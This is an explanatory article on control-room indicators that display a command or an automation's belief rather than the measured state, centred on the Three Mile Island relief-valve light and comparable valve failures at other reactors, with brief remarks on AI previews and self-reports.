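# Displays that show what the automation believes instead of the actual state of the world

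## What a display can report

People who supervise automatic equipment seldom look at the equipment itself. A reactor operator, a pilot or an office worker using a software agent learns its state from a display, such as a lamp, a dial or a line of text. Some displays show what a sensor has detected. Others show the instruction the automatic system has sent, or the state it assumes the equipment is in, and all of these can look alike to the person reading them. The difference matters only when the equipment fails to carry out an instruction, because people may then believe that it has.

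Engineers learned of the problem mostly through accidents. The best known is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a light showed the signal sent to a relief valve, not the valve's position. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 drew attention to a related problem, a missing alert for when two sensors disagreed. Similar questions now arise with AI systems that report on their own work or show people what they are about to do.

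### From the valve to the screen

A relief valve on a pressurised tank, controlled by a computer, opens when the pressure gets too high and should close again afterwards. Its *actual state* is its physical position, whether open, closed or somewhere between, regardless of what any instrument or program shows. A switch at each end of the valve's travel senses that position and produces a *measurement*. The valve's position causes the measurement, but a bent switch or a wet connector can make it wrong. The computer stores and acts on a value for the valve, "open" or "closed", which is its *belief*; the word doesn't imply consciousness. The computer uses this and other stored values to work out a *command*, such as "close the valve", and sends it by wire to a motor or magnet, which may or may not move the valve.

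A green lamp on the operator's panel is marked "closed". The panel's designer can connect it to any of four places. If the lamp is connected to the switches on the valve, it is a *direct indication*, because a sensor on the valve itself drives it. If it is connected to the value in the computer's memory, it shows the computer's belief. If it is connected to the computer's output, it is a *command indicator*. It is also a command indicator if it is connected to the far end of the wire, where the signal reaches the valve, but there it at least confirms that the signal arrived. The operator can't tell which connection the designer chose from the lamp's colour or label, or from its behaviour until the valve sticks.

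In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes an explosion in a US Air Force system to which misleading indicator lights contributed. An operator sent a command to open a relief valve. The valve stayed shut, but the position light and the "open" light on the control board both came on because the circuit sensed only that a signal had reached the valve. The operator believed the valve was open and left the backup valve shut. An extensive safety analysis had put a low probability on both valves failing together. The analysts had not considered the wiring, which hid the first valve's failure and so gave the operator no reason to open the second.

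The commanded state of a device can differ from its actual state for hours. In another of Leveson's cases, an engineer in the cockpit of a B-1A bomber sent a command to close the weapons-bay door during a test, while a mechanic had the door mechanically blocked. The door did not move, but the command stayed active. When the block was removed after maintenance several hours later, the door closed and killed the mechanic.

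Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review control rooms using the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), which distinguishes "demand" from "status". Demand is the state that a control setting or other command has called for, and status is the state actually in effect. Under the guidelines, displays should show actual status where the task requires it, and they should identify which of the two they show. This guideline derives from the commission's 1981 edition. It is a criterion for reviewers and not a legal requirement, so a panel that departs from it can still pass.

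Showing both a valve's requested status and its actual status is not hard. AVEVA's *Valve Status by Color symbol component* (2024), a software manual page, describes control-room symbols that do this with fill colour. AVEVA's *Actuator Position symbol component* (2024) describes a related symbol that takes the valve's position from an "open" switch and a "closed" switch, and has a separate fill for a valve that has reached neither end.

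### A wrong display and a wrong belief

A display can misstate the automation's belief. Leveson describes a nuclear plant that replaced the analog unit behind its alarm screens with a digital one. When the old unit failed, the screens went blank and the operators noticed at once, but when the new one failed, the screens froze on the last picture. She also cites an operating-room device that returned from normal mode to warm-up mode whenever someone adjusted either of two settings. Its alarm messages meant different things in the two modes, but it didn't show which mode it was in or that the mode had changed.

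In other cases the display accurately reports the automation's belief, but the belief is wrong. In one of Leveson's design examples, a mobile robot must put out stabiliser legs before it extends its arm. Its controller sends the command, waits a suitable time, and from then on treats the legs as extended. A screen that reads "legs extended" would report that belief accurately. If a leg has jammed, improving the screen won't help, because the robot needs a sensor on the leg to detect the problem.

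The two faults also need different tests. An engineer can catch a misstated belief by comparing the screen with the values in the computer's memory, but this won't catch a wrong belief because the screen and memory will match. To catch that, someone has to inspect the leg or install a device that observes it directly. With a command indicator, the display may be working correctly, and the error occurs when a person mistakes the command for the actual state.

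### What a reading is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on the difference. In its odds form, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. Odds are the chance that something is so, divided by the chance that it is not. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each of two hypotheses. For a valve that should have closed and may have stuck open:

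odds of "stuck" after the reading = odds before × P(reading if stuck) ÷ P(reading if closed)

A command indicator shows "closed" as soon as the computer sends the command, whether or not the valve closed. After the command is sent, the probability of seeing "closed" is 1 in either case, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the reading doesn't change the odds that the valve is closed.

Some invented numbers show what this means in practice. Suppose that valves of this type stick open on 2% of the occasions when they should close, which gives prior odds of 1 to 49. The command light comes on and reads "closed". The chance that the valve is stuck is still 2%. Now add a position sensor that reads "closed" for 99% of closed valves and, wrongly, for 5% of stuck-open ones. If it reads "closed", the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05, and the chance of a stuck valve falls to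 about 0.1%. If it reads "open", the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95, and the chance rises to about 66%. Counted over 10,000 closings, of which 200 go wrong:

| Reading | Closed valves | Stuck-open valves | Chance that the valve is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command light: "closed" | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Sensor: "closed" | 9,702 | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Sensor: "open" | 98 | 190 | about 66% |

Even with such a good sensor, only 66% of "open" readings are correct, because stuck valves are rare and the 98 false readings from sound valves make up a third of the total. A 66% chance that the valve is stuck open is still ample reason to shut the block valve, a second valve that many plants have in the same line for this purpose.

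A command light reads "closed" whether the valve has closed or stuck open, so it is not evidence for either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* puts it, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Treating the light as evidence that the valve is closed is most harmful when an operator already has grounds to suspect otherwise. Suppose falling pressure has raised the operator's estimate of a stuck valve to 50%. The command light should leave that estimate at 50%, while a "closed" reading from the position sensor would lower it to about 5%. An operator who gives the light as much weight as the sensor would therefore put the chance of a stuck valve at about 5% when it is still 50%.

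The ratio is exactly 1 only for faults that lie beyond the point where the lamp picks up its signal. Suppose a quarter of the failures to close come from a broken command wire and the rest from the valve. A lamp at the computer's end of the wire lights up in all of these cases. A lamp at the valve's end stays dark if the wire is broken, so a lit lamp there lowers the chance of failure from 2% to about 1.5% at best. A lamp that shows the computer's belief is only as reliable as whatever last updated that belief. If the computer copied the value from the position sensor, the lamp is as reliable as the sensor. If the computer wrote "closed" into memory five seconds after sending the command, the lamp shows only that the command was sent, with a five-second delay.

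### Two displays with one source

A careful operator may check the lamp against a second display, such as an on-screen diagram of the plant. If one position sensor drives both, the second reading adds no information. Once the lamp shows "closed", the screen will too, whether or not the valve is stuck, so the second reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. An operator who treats the two readings as independent will put the chance of a stuck valve at about 1 in 19,000, when it is about 1 in 970.

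A second sensor would justify the smaller figure if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but sensors often share a power supply, a cable run or a hot, wet room. Suppose each sensor misses a stuck valve 5% of the time, and one of those five percentage points comes from a shared fault that makes both read "closed". Two "closed" readings then leave a chance of about 1 in 4,100 that the valve is stuck, more than four times the chance with independent sensors. Comparing two or three sensors therefore helps only to the extent that their faults are separate.

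Leveson also argues from incidents that people cannot monitor automation if the information they use depends on it. In June 1980, warnings of a major nuclear attack reached US command headquarters, and the military prepared to retaliate. A failed chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos in routine messages that should have reported no missiles. Officers contacted the warning sensors directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and cancelled the alert. If the officers could have reached the sensors only through the computer, they would have had nothing to check its warnings against. When Leveson wrote, designers were removing many such direct connections because they believed computer displays were enough. A malfunction can also disable the warnings about its effects. When an engine tore away from the wing of a DC-10, it cut lines whose loss disabled the stall warning and the signal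 for mismatched flaps.

### Leveson on models that differ from the process

These cases fit STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's general theory of accidents, which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process it controls. A thermostat's model holds little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller's is enormous. Both models cover the current state of the process, how its variables should relate to each other, and how the state can change. Leveson's most recent statement of the theory, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), uses the word "beliefs" for what the model holds about the current state.

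In this account, accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the process. The controller may then give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, give a correct one at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the descent engines because its model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to leave because he believed that the doors were closed. A model can be wrong from the beginning or become wrong later because of missing or false feedback, a faulty update, or delay. Leveson lists a controller's assumption that its command has been carried out as a common cause of such mismatches. She recommends feedback on each command's effect, rather than on its arrival. She also wants software to mark every variable "unknown" at start-up and after any interruption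 until new feedback arrives.

In 2014, an explosion occurred at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene after maintenance. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, which had been true of an earlier version. Hot spots formed where the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect them, so even a more faithful display of the sensor readings would not have shown them. The operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. Leveson stresses that the protective devices worked as designed.

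That breadth is also a weakness. With hindsight, one can describe almost any accident as a mismatch between somebody's model and the facts. Leveson picks her cases to illustrate the theory, so they cannot establish how often misleading displays cause accidents. The theory is more useful for reviewing a design, because the engineer has to ask, for each value a controller acts on, what would correct that value if it were wrong.

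### Norman on feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed poor feedback for the fact that people so often notice the mismatch late. Many readers of Bainbridge (1983) concluded instead that there was too much automation. One of the "ironies of automation" she described is that designers leave people to handle exactly those abnormal conditions that the machine cannot.

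Two of Norman's cases involve autopilots. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the other case, from a 1987 incident report, fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further. The pilots noticed the wheel only after the flight engineer remarked on an odd fuel reading. The third case involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain became incapacitated. The first officer did not realise it because this captain hardly ever answered callouts.

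Norman then asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands the controls to an autopilot and another who hands them to a first officer. A first officer who had to correct more and more would probably say so, while the autopilot makes its corrections without telling the crew. Norman suggests that designers understandably leave such feedback out because the automation works without it. He concludes that the automation of his day was not powerful enough, since it could take over the flying but could not keep a crew informed as a colleague would. He concedes that nobody yet knew how to build that in general, and that more alarms would only irritate. Looking back on the article years later, Norman said its warning was that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors learn complacency.

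The comparison of the two captains is a thought experiment, and the Cape Cod crash counts somewhat against it, because the two people involved failed to keep each other informed. A small replication that Norman reports is better evidence. In a simulator, a flight engineer again missed the turned wheel, although it was in plain view and he had read the report of the original incident. Driving a display from the right source is therefore not enough, because the crew also has to notice what it shows.

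A displayed command can be evidence about the world. In Norman's fuel leak case, the turned wheel displayed the autopilot's command to the control surfaces. It was good evidence of the leak because the autopilot continuously calculated that command from the aircraft's measured attitude, and with balanced tanks it would have held the wheel level. A command is informative about the world to the extent that it responds to measurements of it. A "close" command that is sent once and stays the same whatever the valve does next gives no information about the valve.

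### Displays of the future

Everything so far concerns *status displays*, which show something that exists now. If a status display rests on a command or an assumption, an engineer can in principle put a sensor on the equipment and display a measurement instead. A *preview* is a description, list, picture or video of what an AI system predicts its next actions will do, shown before it acts. An engineer can't replace a preview with a measurement, because the predicted result, such as a valve being closed ten seconds from now, hasn't happened yet.

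Control rooms had something similar, called predictor displays, long before AI systems did. These use fast simulation or a mathematical model to project the effect of a control action, or the course of a disturbance if nobody intervenes. The NRC guidelines recommend support for projecting future states where safe operation requires it. Leveson is warier, writing that wrong projections can cause accidents and that people who see few errors in them may stop making their own predictions.

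Bayes' rule still applies to a preview, but its likelihood ratio has to come from a record of past previews and what followed them. A preview that shows the valve closing before every attempt, including the ones that fail, has a ratio of 1 and is no more informative than the command light. To be more informative, it has to show trouble more often before failed attempts than before successful ones.

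A preview can also be wrong for several reasons at once. The system may have a wrong belief about the current state, predict the effects of the action badly, or do something other than what it showed. A sensor can check the belief before the system acts. The prediction can only be checked after the action, with a *read-back*, which is a fresh check of the actual state made by a different route from the command. If the action cannot be undone, the read-back comes too late to prevent the harm.

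## The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was running at 97% of full power. The coolant, water under high pressure, carried heat from the reactor core to two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of coolant with a cushion of steam on top, kept the pressure steady. The relief valve was at the top of this tank, and whatever escaped through it went down a pipe to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor.

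At 36 seconds past the hour, one of the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, and others followed. The turbine shut down automatically. The coolant could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose, and at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi) the control system opened the relief valve, as it should have. About eight seconds into the accident, the reactor shut down too. Pressure then fell, and at 2,205 psi, about 13 seconds in, the control system cut power to the pilot valve, a small electrical valve that operates the relief valve. The relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

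The nuclear reaction had stopped, but radioactive material in the core still gave off about 6% as much heat as it had before the shutdown, so the core still needed water to carry the heat away. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the relief valve and a drain line that the operators were using. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reports that the operators took 138 minutes to shut the block valve. Other accounts put the closing at 6:22 a.m., after about 142 minutes. By then, the top of the core was probably already out of the water.

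### One red light

The relief valve's only status indicator was a red light on the control panel. It came on when the control system sent the electrical signal to open the valve, and it went out when that signal ended. Its label read "Light on - RC-RV2 open" (RC-RV2 was the plant's name for the valve). The light therefore showed the command, but its label described the valve's actual state. The label also gave no meaning for a dark light, which operators had learned to take as "closed", according to Malone and colleagues.

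| Signal to open | Valve | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| On | Opens | On |
| On | Stays shut | On |
| Ended | Closes | Off |
| Ended | Sticks open | Off |
| On, but the bulb has failed | Opens | Off |

The fourth line of the table shows what happened in the accident. The last line shows a separate weakness. The panel had no lamp test, so an operator who saw a dark light could not rule out a dead bulb or a broken circuit. Bulbs in some of the control room's illuminated push-buttons were so awkward to change that operators generally waited for a plant shutdown to do it.

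Malone and colleagues compared the light with MIL-STD-1472B, the US military's design standard for human engineering. The light broke two rules in one paragraph of the standard. The first forbids using the absence of a signal, or a light going out, to show that something is ready or that an action is complete. The second requires a change in a display to stand for a change in "functional status rather than results of control actuation alone".

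Following one rule would not have satisfied the other. If the designers had added a green "closed" lamp that came on when the signal to open ended, operators would no longer have had to interpret a dark light, but the lamp would have come on that morning while the valve was still open. A position sensor wired to the single red light would have kept it on while the valve was open, but a dead bulb would still have looked like a closed valve.

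The second rule explicitly required a distinction between a command and an actual state. It was in force before anyone installed the light, but it applied to military equipment, not civilian power plants. Malone and colleagues concluded that planning for human engineering at Unit 2 was "virtually nonexistent", and that the nuclear industry and its regulator had virtually ignored human error.

### How the light came to be there

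Unit 2 originally had no indicator for the relief valve. The light was added in response to an incident on 29 March 1978, a day short of a year before the accident, which the NRC's *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2* describes. The new reactor was undergoing tests at zero power. For one test, staff had disconnected the backup supply to one of the plant's essential 120-volt circuits. A control module then failed and blew the fuses of the inverter feeding the circuit. The circuit lost power, and the relief valve opened.

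The operators did not realise that the relief valve had opened, because nothing in the control room showed its position. Emergency cooling started when the pressure had dropped to 1,650 psi. After four minutes, power returned to the circuit and the valve closed, before anyone had diagnosed the problem.

The plant's owners then started redesigning the valve to close instead of opening if it lost power. They also installed the red light. The NRC entry lists the light as "relief valve position indication". Like the label on the panel, this wrongly implies that operators could see whether the valve was open.

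The new light would probably have worked in the incident that prompted it. A diagram in the entry traces the valve's opening to a pressure switch that failed in the closed position, which acted as an electrical signal to open the valve. A lamp driven by that signal should have lit up, as long as it still had power. In 1979 the control system worked correctly but the valve did not, so the fault lay beyond the point where the lamp picked up its signal. The owners had installed a light that could not detect this kind of failure, although relief valves had already stuck open at other reactors from the same manufacturer.

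A position sensor would have detected both. The plant's owners did not class the relief valve as "safety-related", so their quality-assurance programme did not cover it. This may be why nobody challenged the choice of signal, but it doesn't explain why the designers chose it.

### Why the other evidence did not correct it

As explained in the earlier valve-lamp example, the dark light was no evidence that the valve had closed. Several other instruments responded to the leak, but the operators had an innocent explanation for each reading.

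The plant had no gauge for flow through the relief valve. The closest substitute was a thermometer on the valve's outlet pipe, which escaping steam would heat. During the accident the thermometer reached 285°F. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to shut the block valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or a neighbouring valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the thermometer normally read close to 200°F. Operators had left the block valve open for weeks while the pipe was well above 130°F. If they had followed the second procedure, the closed block valve would have prevented coolant from escaping through the stuck relief valve.

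The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 230°F. He later testified that he thought the valve had opened briefly at the start and the pipe was still cooling. That explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes, but less so after an hour. Malone and colleagues found that nobody had told the operators how hot the pipe should get after the valve opened, or how fast it should cool. The operators also had no guidance on how much hotter the pipe could safely be than the outlet pipes of the plant's other safety valves, which were at about 220°F.

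Operators could also check the drain tank. The plant's procedure for pressurizer failures listed high pressure and temperature in this tank among the main symptoms of a failed relief valve. But the tank's gauges were on a panel outside the main operating area, so an operator had to leave the controls to read them. No chart recorded their values over time, so an operator who walked to the panel saw only the current readings and could not tell whether they were rising.

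Fifteen minutes into the accident, the tank's safety disc burst, and water spread across the floor of the containment building. An alarm had already warned of high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks there. The operators knew about the water but did not connect it with the relief valve. After about an hour, they began to suspect a leak in one of the steam generators, because its water level kept rising after they had shut its supply valves. At about 87 minutes they isolated that generator, and the pressure in the containment building fell a little. Malone and colleagues note that this drop tended to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

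### The water level in the pressurizer

No instrument at Unit 2 measured how much water covered the core, so operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer. This works in normal operation because the pressurizer is the highest part of a closed system and holds its only pocket of steam. If the pressurizer contains water, everything below it must be full.

The water level in the pressurizer rose even as water escaped through the stuck-open relief valve. At first the pumps added water faster than the valve let it out. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the coolant warmed up and expanded. After about six minutes the pressure was so low that the coolant began to boil inside the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge measured the level correctly throughout, but the level no longer indicated how much water was in the system.

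About two minutes into the accident, the emergency injection pumps started automatically and began adding some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. If the operators had left them running, the accident would have been minor. But they had been strongly warned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure would be hard to control without the steam cushion. At three minutes 28 seconds, the pressurizer's water level passed its normal upper limit of 260 inches on a 400-inch scale and was still rising. About a minute later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

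The low pressure should have made the operators doubt the level. According to Malone and colleagues, the operators thought the pressure was falling because the pressurizer had lost its steam cushion, which they had never seen in the training simulator. The emergency procedure for a loss of coolant described low pressure with a low level. A leak at the top of the pressurizer produces low pressure and a high level, so the written symptoms did not match what the operators saw.

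The operators were also busy. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and another operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The shift supervisor and one of the two control room operators spent most of the first hour dealing with trouble in the water supply to the steam generators.

### The reconstruction by the Essex Corporation

In August 1979, an NRC inquiry hired the Essex Corporation, the consulting firm where Malone and colleagues worked, to find out how far the control room, the procedures and the training had caused the operators' errors. The researchers built a full-size copy of the control room from foam board and 280 exact-scale photographs of the panels. The crew from the night of the accident walked through what they had done in the first 150 minutes, while the researchers corrected their own timeline. The researchers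 also interviewed operators, assessed the real panels with a US Army checklist, and compared the control room with those of two plants of the same age, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and Oconee in South Carolina.

The pressurizer displays failed 48 of the 50 criteria that applied to them. Red lights had 14 meanings across the control room, compared with six at Calvert Cliffs and four at Oconee. A short operator standing at the main desk could not see 503 of the roughly 1,900 displays on the upright panels behind it. Oconee had two such hidden displays and Calvert Cliffs had none in its main area, so designers of the period could avoid the problem.

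The mock-up was well suited to such questions, since a photograph of a panel is enough to show whether someone can see or reach it. It was less useful for finding out what the operators had looked at and believed, because the walk-through took place at least four months after the accident, when the crew already knew that the valve had stuck open.

The weakness matters most for the light. When the level passed its upper limit, Malone and colleagues write, "it is assumed that the operator checked" the light and dismissed the relief valve as the cause. Yet in their analysis of the same events they state as fact that the light "clearly misled the operators", a plausible conclusion that depends on that assumption.

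### How much the light caused

Zewe's testimony gives the conclusion some support. Someone who attributes a hot pipe to leftover heat must think the valve has closed. But Zewe could have thought so without the light, because the pressure had dropped below the point at which the valve normally closed, and operators do not usually expect an automatic valve to stick.

The March 1978 incident is the closest comparison without the light. The same valve at the same plant was open and had no indicator, and the operators failed to notice then too. This suggests that the lack of reliable information about the valve was much of the problem, and that the misleading light may have contributed less than accounts of the accident usually imply. But the incident lasted only four minutes, so it can't show whether operators without the light would have checked the outlet pipe or the drain tank within the next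 half-hour.

The way the error ended is another reason not to give the light too much weight. Malone and colleagues say that the operators finally compared the outlet temperatures and suspected a leak. Frederick testified on one occasion that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested shutting the block valve, and on another that the crew shut it because they could think of nothing else to try. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer had also asked about the block valve in a telephone call shortly after six. Malone and colleagues stress that people new to the problem worked out that the valve was open. People who arrived in the control room later saw the same dark light as the crew, but they had not spent two hours explaining away the other readings.

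Shutting the block valve was also the best available test of whether the relief valve was stuck open, and more informative than any reading on the panel. When the crew shut the block valve, the pressure in the containment building dropped immediately and the coolant pressure began to rise, which showed that the relief valve had been open. They could have tried this in the first ten minutes with little downside.

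The mistaken belief about the valve would not have damaged the core if the operators had not also cut the injection flow. Frederick testified that he cut it because the pressurizer level was rising. Malone and colleagues list the light first among the causes of the failure to isolate the valve. They also count it among the design faults that contributed to the cut in injection, because it delayed the recognition of a leak, but their closing list of causes for that error omits it and names the missing core-level gauge, the training and the procedures. The two errors are connected, since an operator who knew that the valve was open would have had good reason to keep injecting water. But the crew did not restore full injection until nearly an hour after they shut the block valve, and by 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

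A true position light could have prevented the accident only if someone had noticed it, and correct lights can go unnoticed in a crowded control room. Two other valves, in the emergency water lines to the steam generators, were closed when they should have been open, and lights on the panel correctly showed this. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Faust found the closed valves after eight minutes, when he scanned that part of the panel. Still, if the crew had found the stuck relief valve in eight minutes instead of 138, the plant would have lost only a small part of the coolant.

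Investigators agreed more about the causes of the accident than about how to describe the operators' part in it. The President's Commission found a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures. In its account, equipment failures helped keep the staff from recognising the plant's condition, and poor training left them unprepared, but their own actions and omissions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. Malone and colleagues accepted that the operators had made errors but denied that any deficiency in the operators had caused them. Zewe had the highest score of any operator at the plant in the latest requalification examination, and both of the control room operators whose scores were available were in the upper half. Malone and colleagues' firm specialised in human factors and could be expected to find fault with the design, but the scores make it hard to argue that a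 more capable crew from the same plant would have done better.

The NRC addressed both errors. In a bulletin after the accident, it told plants to instruct operators not to rely on pressurizer level alone, but to check pressure and other readings too. *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* describes the NRC's later programme of changes, which included positive indication of relief-valve position. The instruction about the level needed no new wiring. Operators who followed it might have left the injection pumps running, which could have kept the core covered even with the valve stuck open and the red light dark.

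## Relief-valve indicators at other reactors

Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974, Oconee in South Carolina in 1975 and Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977. None of these events damaged a core. The control rooms had different indicators for the valve, so the events offer a rough test of whether operators find the fault sooner when they can see the valve's actual position.

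### Beznau, 1974

Ross (1979) sent the records of the Beznau event to US plant owners on the NRC's behalf in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*. Unit 1 was running near full power on 20 August 1974 when one of its two turbines shut down. The valves that should have carried off the unused steam stayed shut, the coolant pressure rose, and both of the plant's relief valves opened. Eleven seconds later, one of them closed on an automatic signal. The other stayed open because its yoke, the cast-iron frame that holds the valve's actuator, had broken at a large flaw in the metal. Low pressure shut the reactor down 37 seconds after that, and an operator closed the block valve two to three minutes later, when the relief valve had been stuck open for about three minutes.

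In May 1979, a Swiss official told NRC staff by telephone that the control room had an "open" indication triggered by a limit switch on the valve's stem. A limit switch is an electrical contact that a moving part pushes at the end of its travel. The operator had also seen the temperature and pressure rise in the drain tank. Ashok Thadani of the NRC, who wrote up the conversation, concluded that the valve and tank readings had probably given the operator enough information to diagnose the problem fairly quickly.

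The evidence that the switch made the difference is weak. The official spoke nearly five years after the event. Engineers from Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, completed a report within two weeks of the event. Neither that report nor the owner's explains how the operator recognised the fault, though the owner's report mentions several alarms from the drain tank.

The Westinghouse engineers also recommended two new alarms so that operators would know for certain whether each relief valve had opened. They proposed to trigger the alarms with the pressure signals that controlled the valves, so the alarms would have shown only what each valve had been commanded to do. A valve at the plant had just failed to follow its command.

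### Oconee and Davis-Besse

Oconee Unit 3 had the same manufacturer as the Three Mile Island reactor, Babcock & Wilcox. On 13 June 1975 it was shutting down for maintenance and had reached about 15% power when its relief valve opened and stayed open. Crystals had built up on a lever of the pilot valve. The panel lights did not show that the valve was open. By the time someone shut the block valve, the pressure had fallen to 720 psi, about a third of normal.

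The plant's owner, Duke Power, treated the event mainly as a breach of the reactor's cooling-rate limit. Its *Abnormal Occurrence Report AO-287/75-7* (1975) blames the operator for not allowing for the first sudden drop in temperature when choosing the later cooling rate. The company repaired the valve and promised to work out a safe cooling rate after any similar event, but its corrective actions did not include the lights.

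Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, was at 9% power in September 1977 when its relief valve stuck open. The operators had no direct indication of the valve's position and took about 20 minutes to find the fault and isolate the valve.

| Reactor | Valve indicator | Power before the event | Time until the block valve was shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beznau 1, 1974 | Switch on the valve stem | Near full | About 3 minutes |
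| Oconee 3, 1975 | Lights that did not show the valve open | About 15% | Not established; pressure had fallen to 720 psi |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | No direct indication | 9% | About 20 minutes |
| Three Mile Island 2, 1979 | Light driven by the command | 97% | About 140 minutes |

The three known times are in the order one would expect if a position switch helps, but they are too few to establish that it does. If the indicator made no difference, Beznau would still have had a one-in-three chance of the shortest time. Three Mile Island's crew took about seven times as long as Davis-Besse's, though neither plant had direct indication, and Davis-Besse's crew took about seven times as long as Beznau's. Whatever caused the first difference might also explain the second.

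Beznau's steam generators also kept their normal water supply throughout, while Three Mile Island's lost theirs, and the crew there spent much of the first hour dealing with the loss. Beznau's operator was monitoring the drain tank, but at Three Mile Island the drain tank gauges were outside the main operating area.

Beznau's pressurizer level also rose misleadingly and went off the top of the scale. But emergency injection there started only when pressure and level were both low, which did not happen until 11 minutes after the shutdown, when the leak had stopped. The crew therefore had no injection pumps to turn off while the level was high, so their success can't show whether a position indicator would have kept the Three Mile Island operators from cutting the injection flow.

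A reactor's power level affects how dangerous a delay is more than how long it lasts. As a rough guide, a core that has been running at 9% power gives off about a tenth as much heat after shutdown as one that has been running at 97%. The 20-minute delay at Davis-Besse was therefore far less dangerous than the same delay would have been at Three Mile Island.

Beznau shows that a plant could have a switch on its relief valve five years before the Three Mile Island accident. The events also show that valves stick for unrelated reasons, such as a poor casting at Beznau and a dirty lever at Oconee. Fixing one of these causes would not have prevented the other fault, but a sensor on the valve could have detected both.

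Relief valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants had opened about 150 times, with three recorded failures to close, or about 2%. A light that follows the command is correct after the other 98% of openings, so operators would have learned from experience to trust it.

### The rules after 1979

NUREG-0578, the NRC's first set of lessons from the accident, published in July 1979, addressed the light in item 2.1.3.a. It called for a positive indication in the control room, taken from either a reliable valve-position detector or a reliable indication of flow in the valve's discharge pipe. The requirement also covered safety valves, which are spring-loaded, open at a higher pressure and have no block valve.

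According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, the agency required position indication for both operating plants and applicants under item II.D.3 of its action plan. NUREG-0737, which clarified the plan in 1980, called for an unambiguous indication of "open" or "closed", with an alarm. It also called for plant owners to analyse how operators would use the new display in an emergency, when they would have other alarms to attend to. Unlike the control-room review guidelines, the core of this requirement is law for new applications. Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(xi) requires direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed.

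Limit switches are the usual way to sense valve position. They are simple and respond at once, but they need a part outside the valve that moves with the part blocking the flow. In many pilot-operated valves, the main disc is sealed inside the body. A switch on the pilot valve's lever would show only the pilot valve's position, and the main disc might not have followed.

An *acoustic monitor* senses flow instead. Steam rushing through an open valve makes the metal vibrate, and a sensor clamped to the valve or its discharge pipe turns the vibration into an electrical signal. Electronics amplify the signal, filter out frequencies that come mostly from other machinery, and measure its average strength. The monitor compares this with the strength expected from a fully open valve and displays the result as a percentage of full flow. It can also trigger an alarm when the result exceeds a set level.

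An acoustic monitor detects the noise of flow through a relief valve. The noise stops as soon as the flow does, unlike the heat measured by the outlet-pipe thermometer at Three Mile Island. However, the monitor can also pick up vibration from a neighbouring valve, and it may miss a small leak.

When the block valve is shut, a limit switch can still show that the relief valve is open, while an acoustic monitor reads close to zero because nothing is flowing. The monitor then shows that the leak has stopped, but not whether it would start again if someone reopened the block valve. In 1985, operators at Davis-Besse had to decide whether to reopen it.

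### The second failure at Davis-Besse

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, Davis-Besse was at 90% power when one of its two main feedwater pumps stopped. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes twelve malfunctions in the next half-hour. The reactor shut down within 30 seconds. Two valves then closed without cause and cut off steam to the other main pump. An operator who tried to start the backup supply early pressed the wrong two buttons, and both backup pumps shut down. The steam generators boiled almost dry and could no longer remove enough heat from the coolant, whose pressure rose until the relief valve opened.

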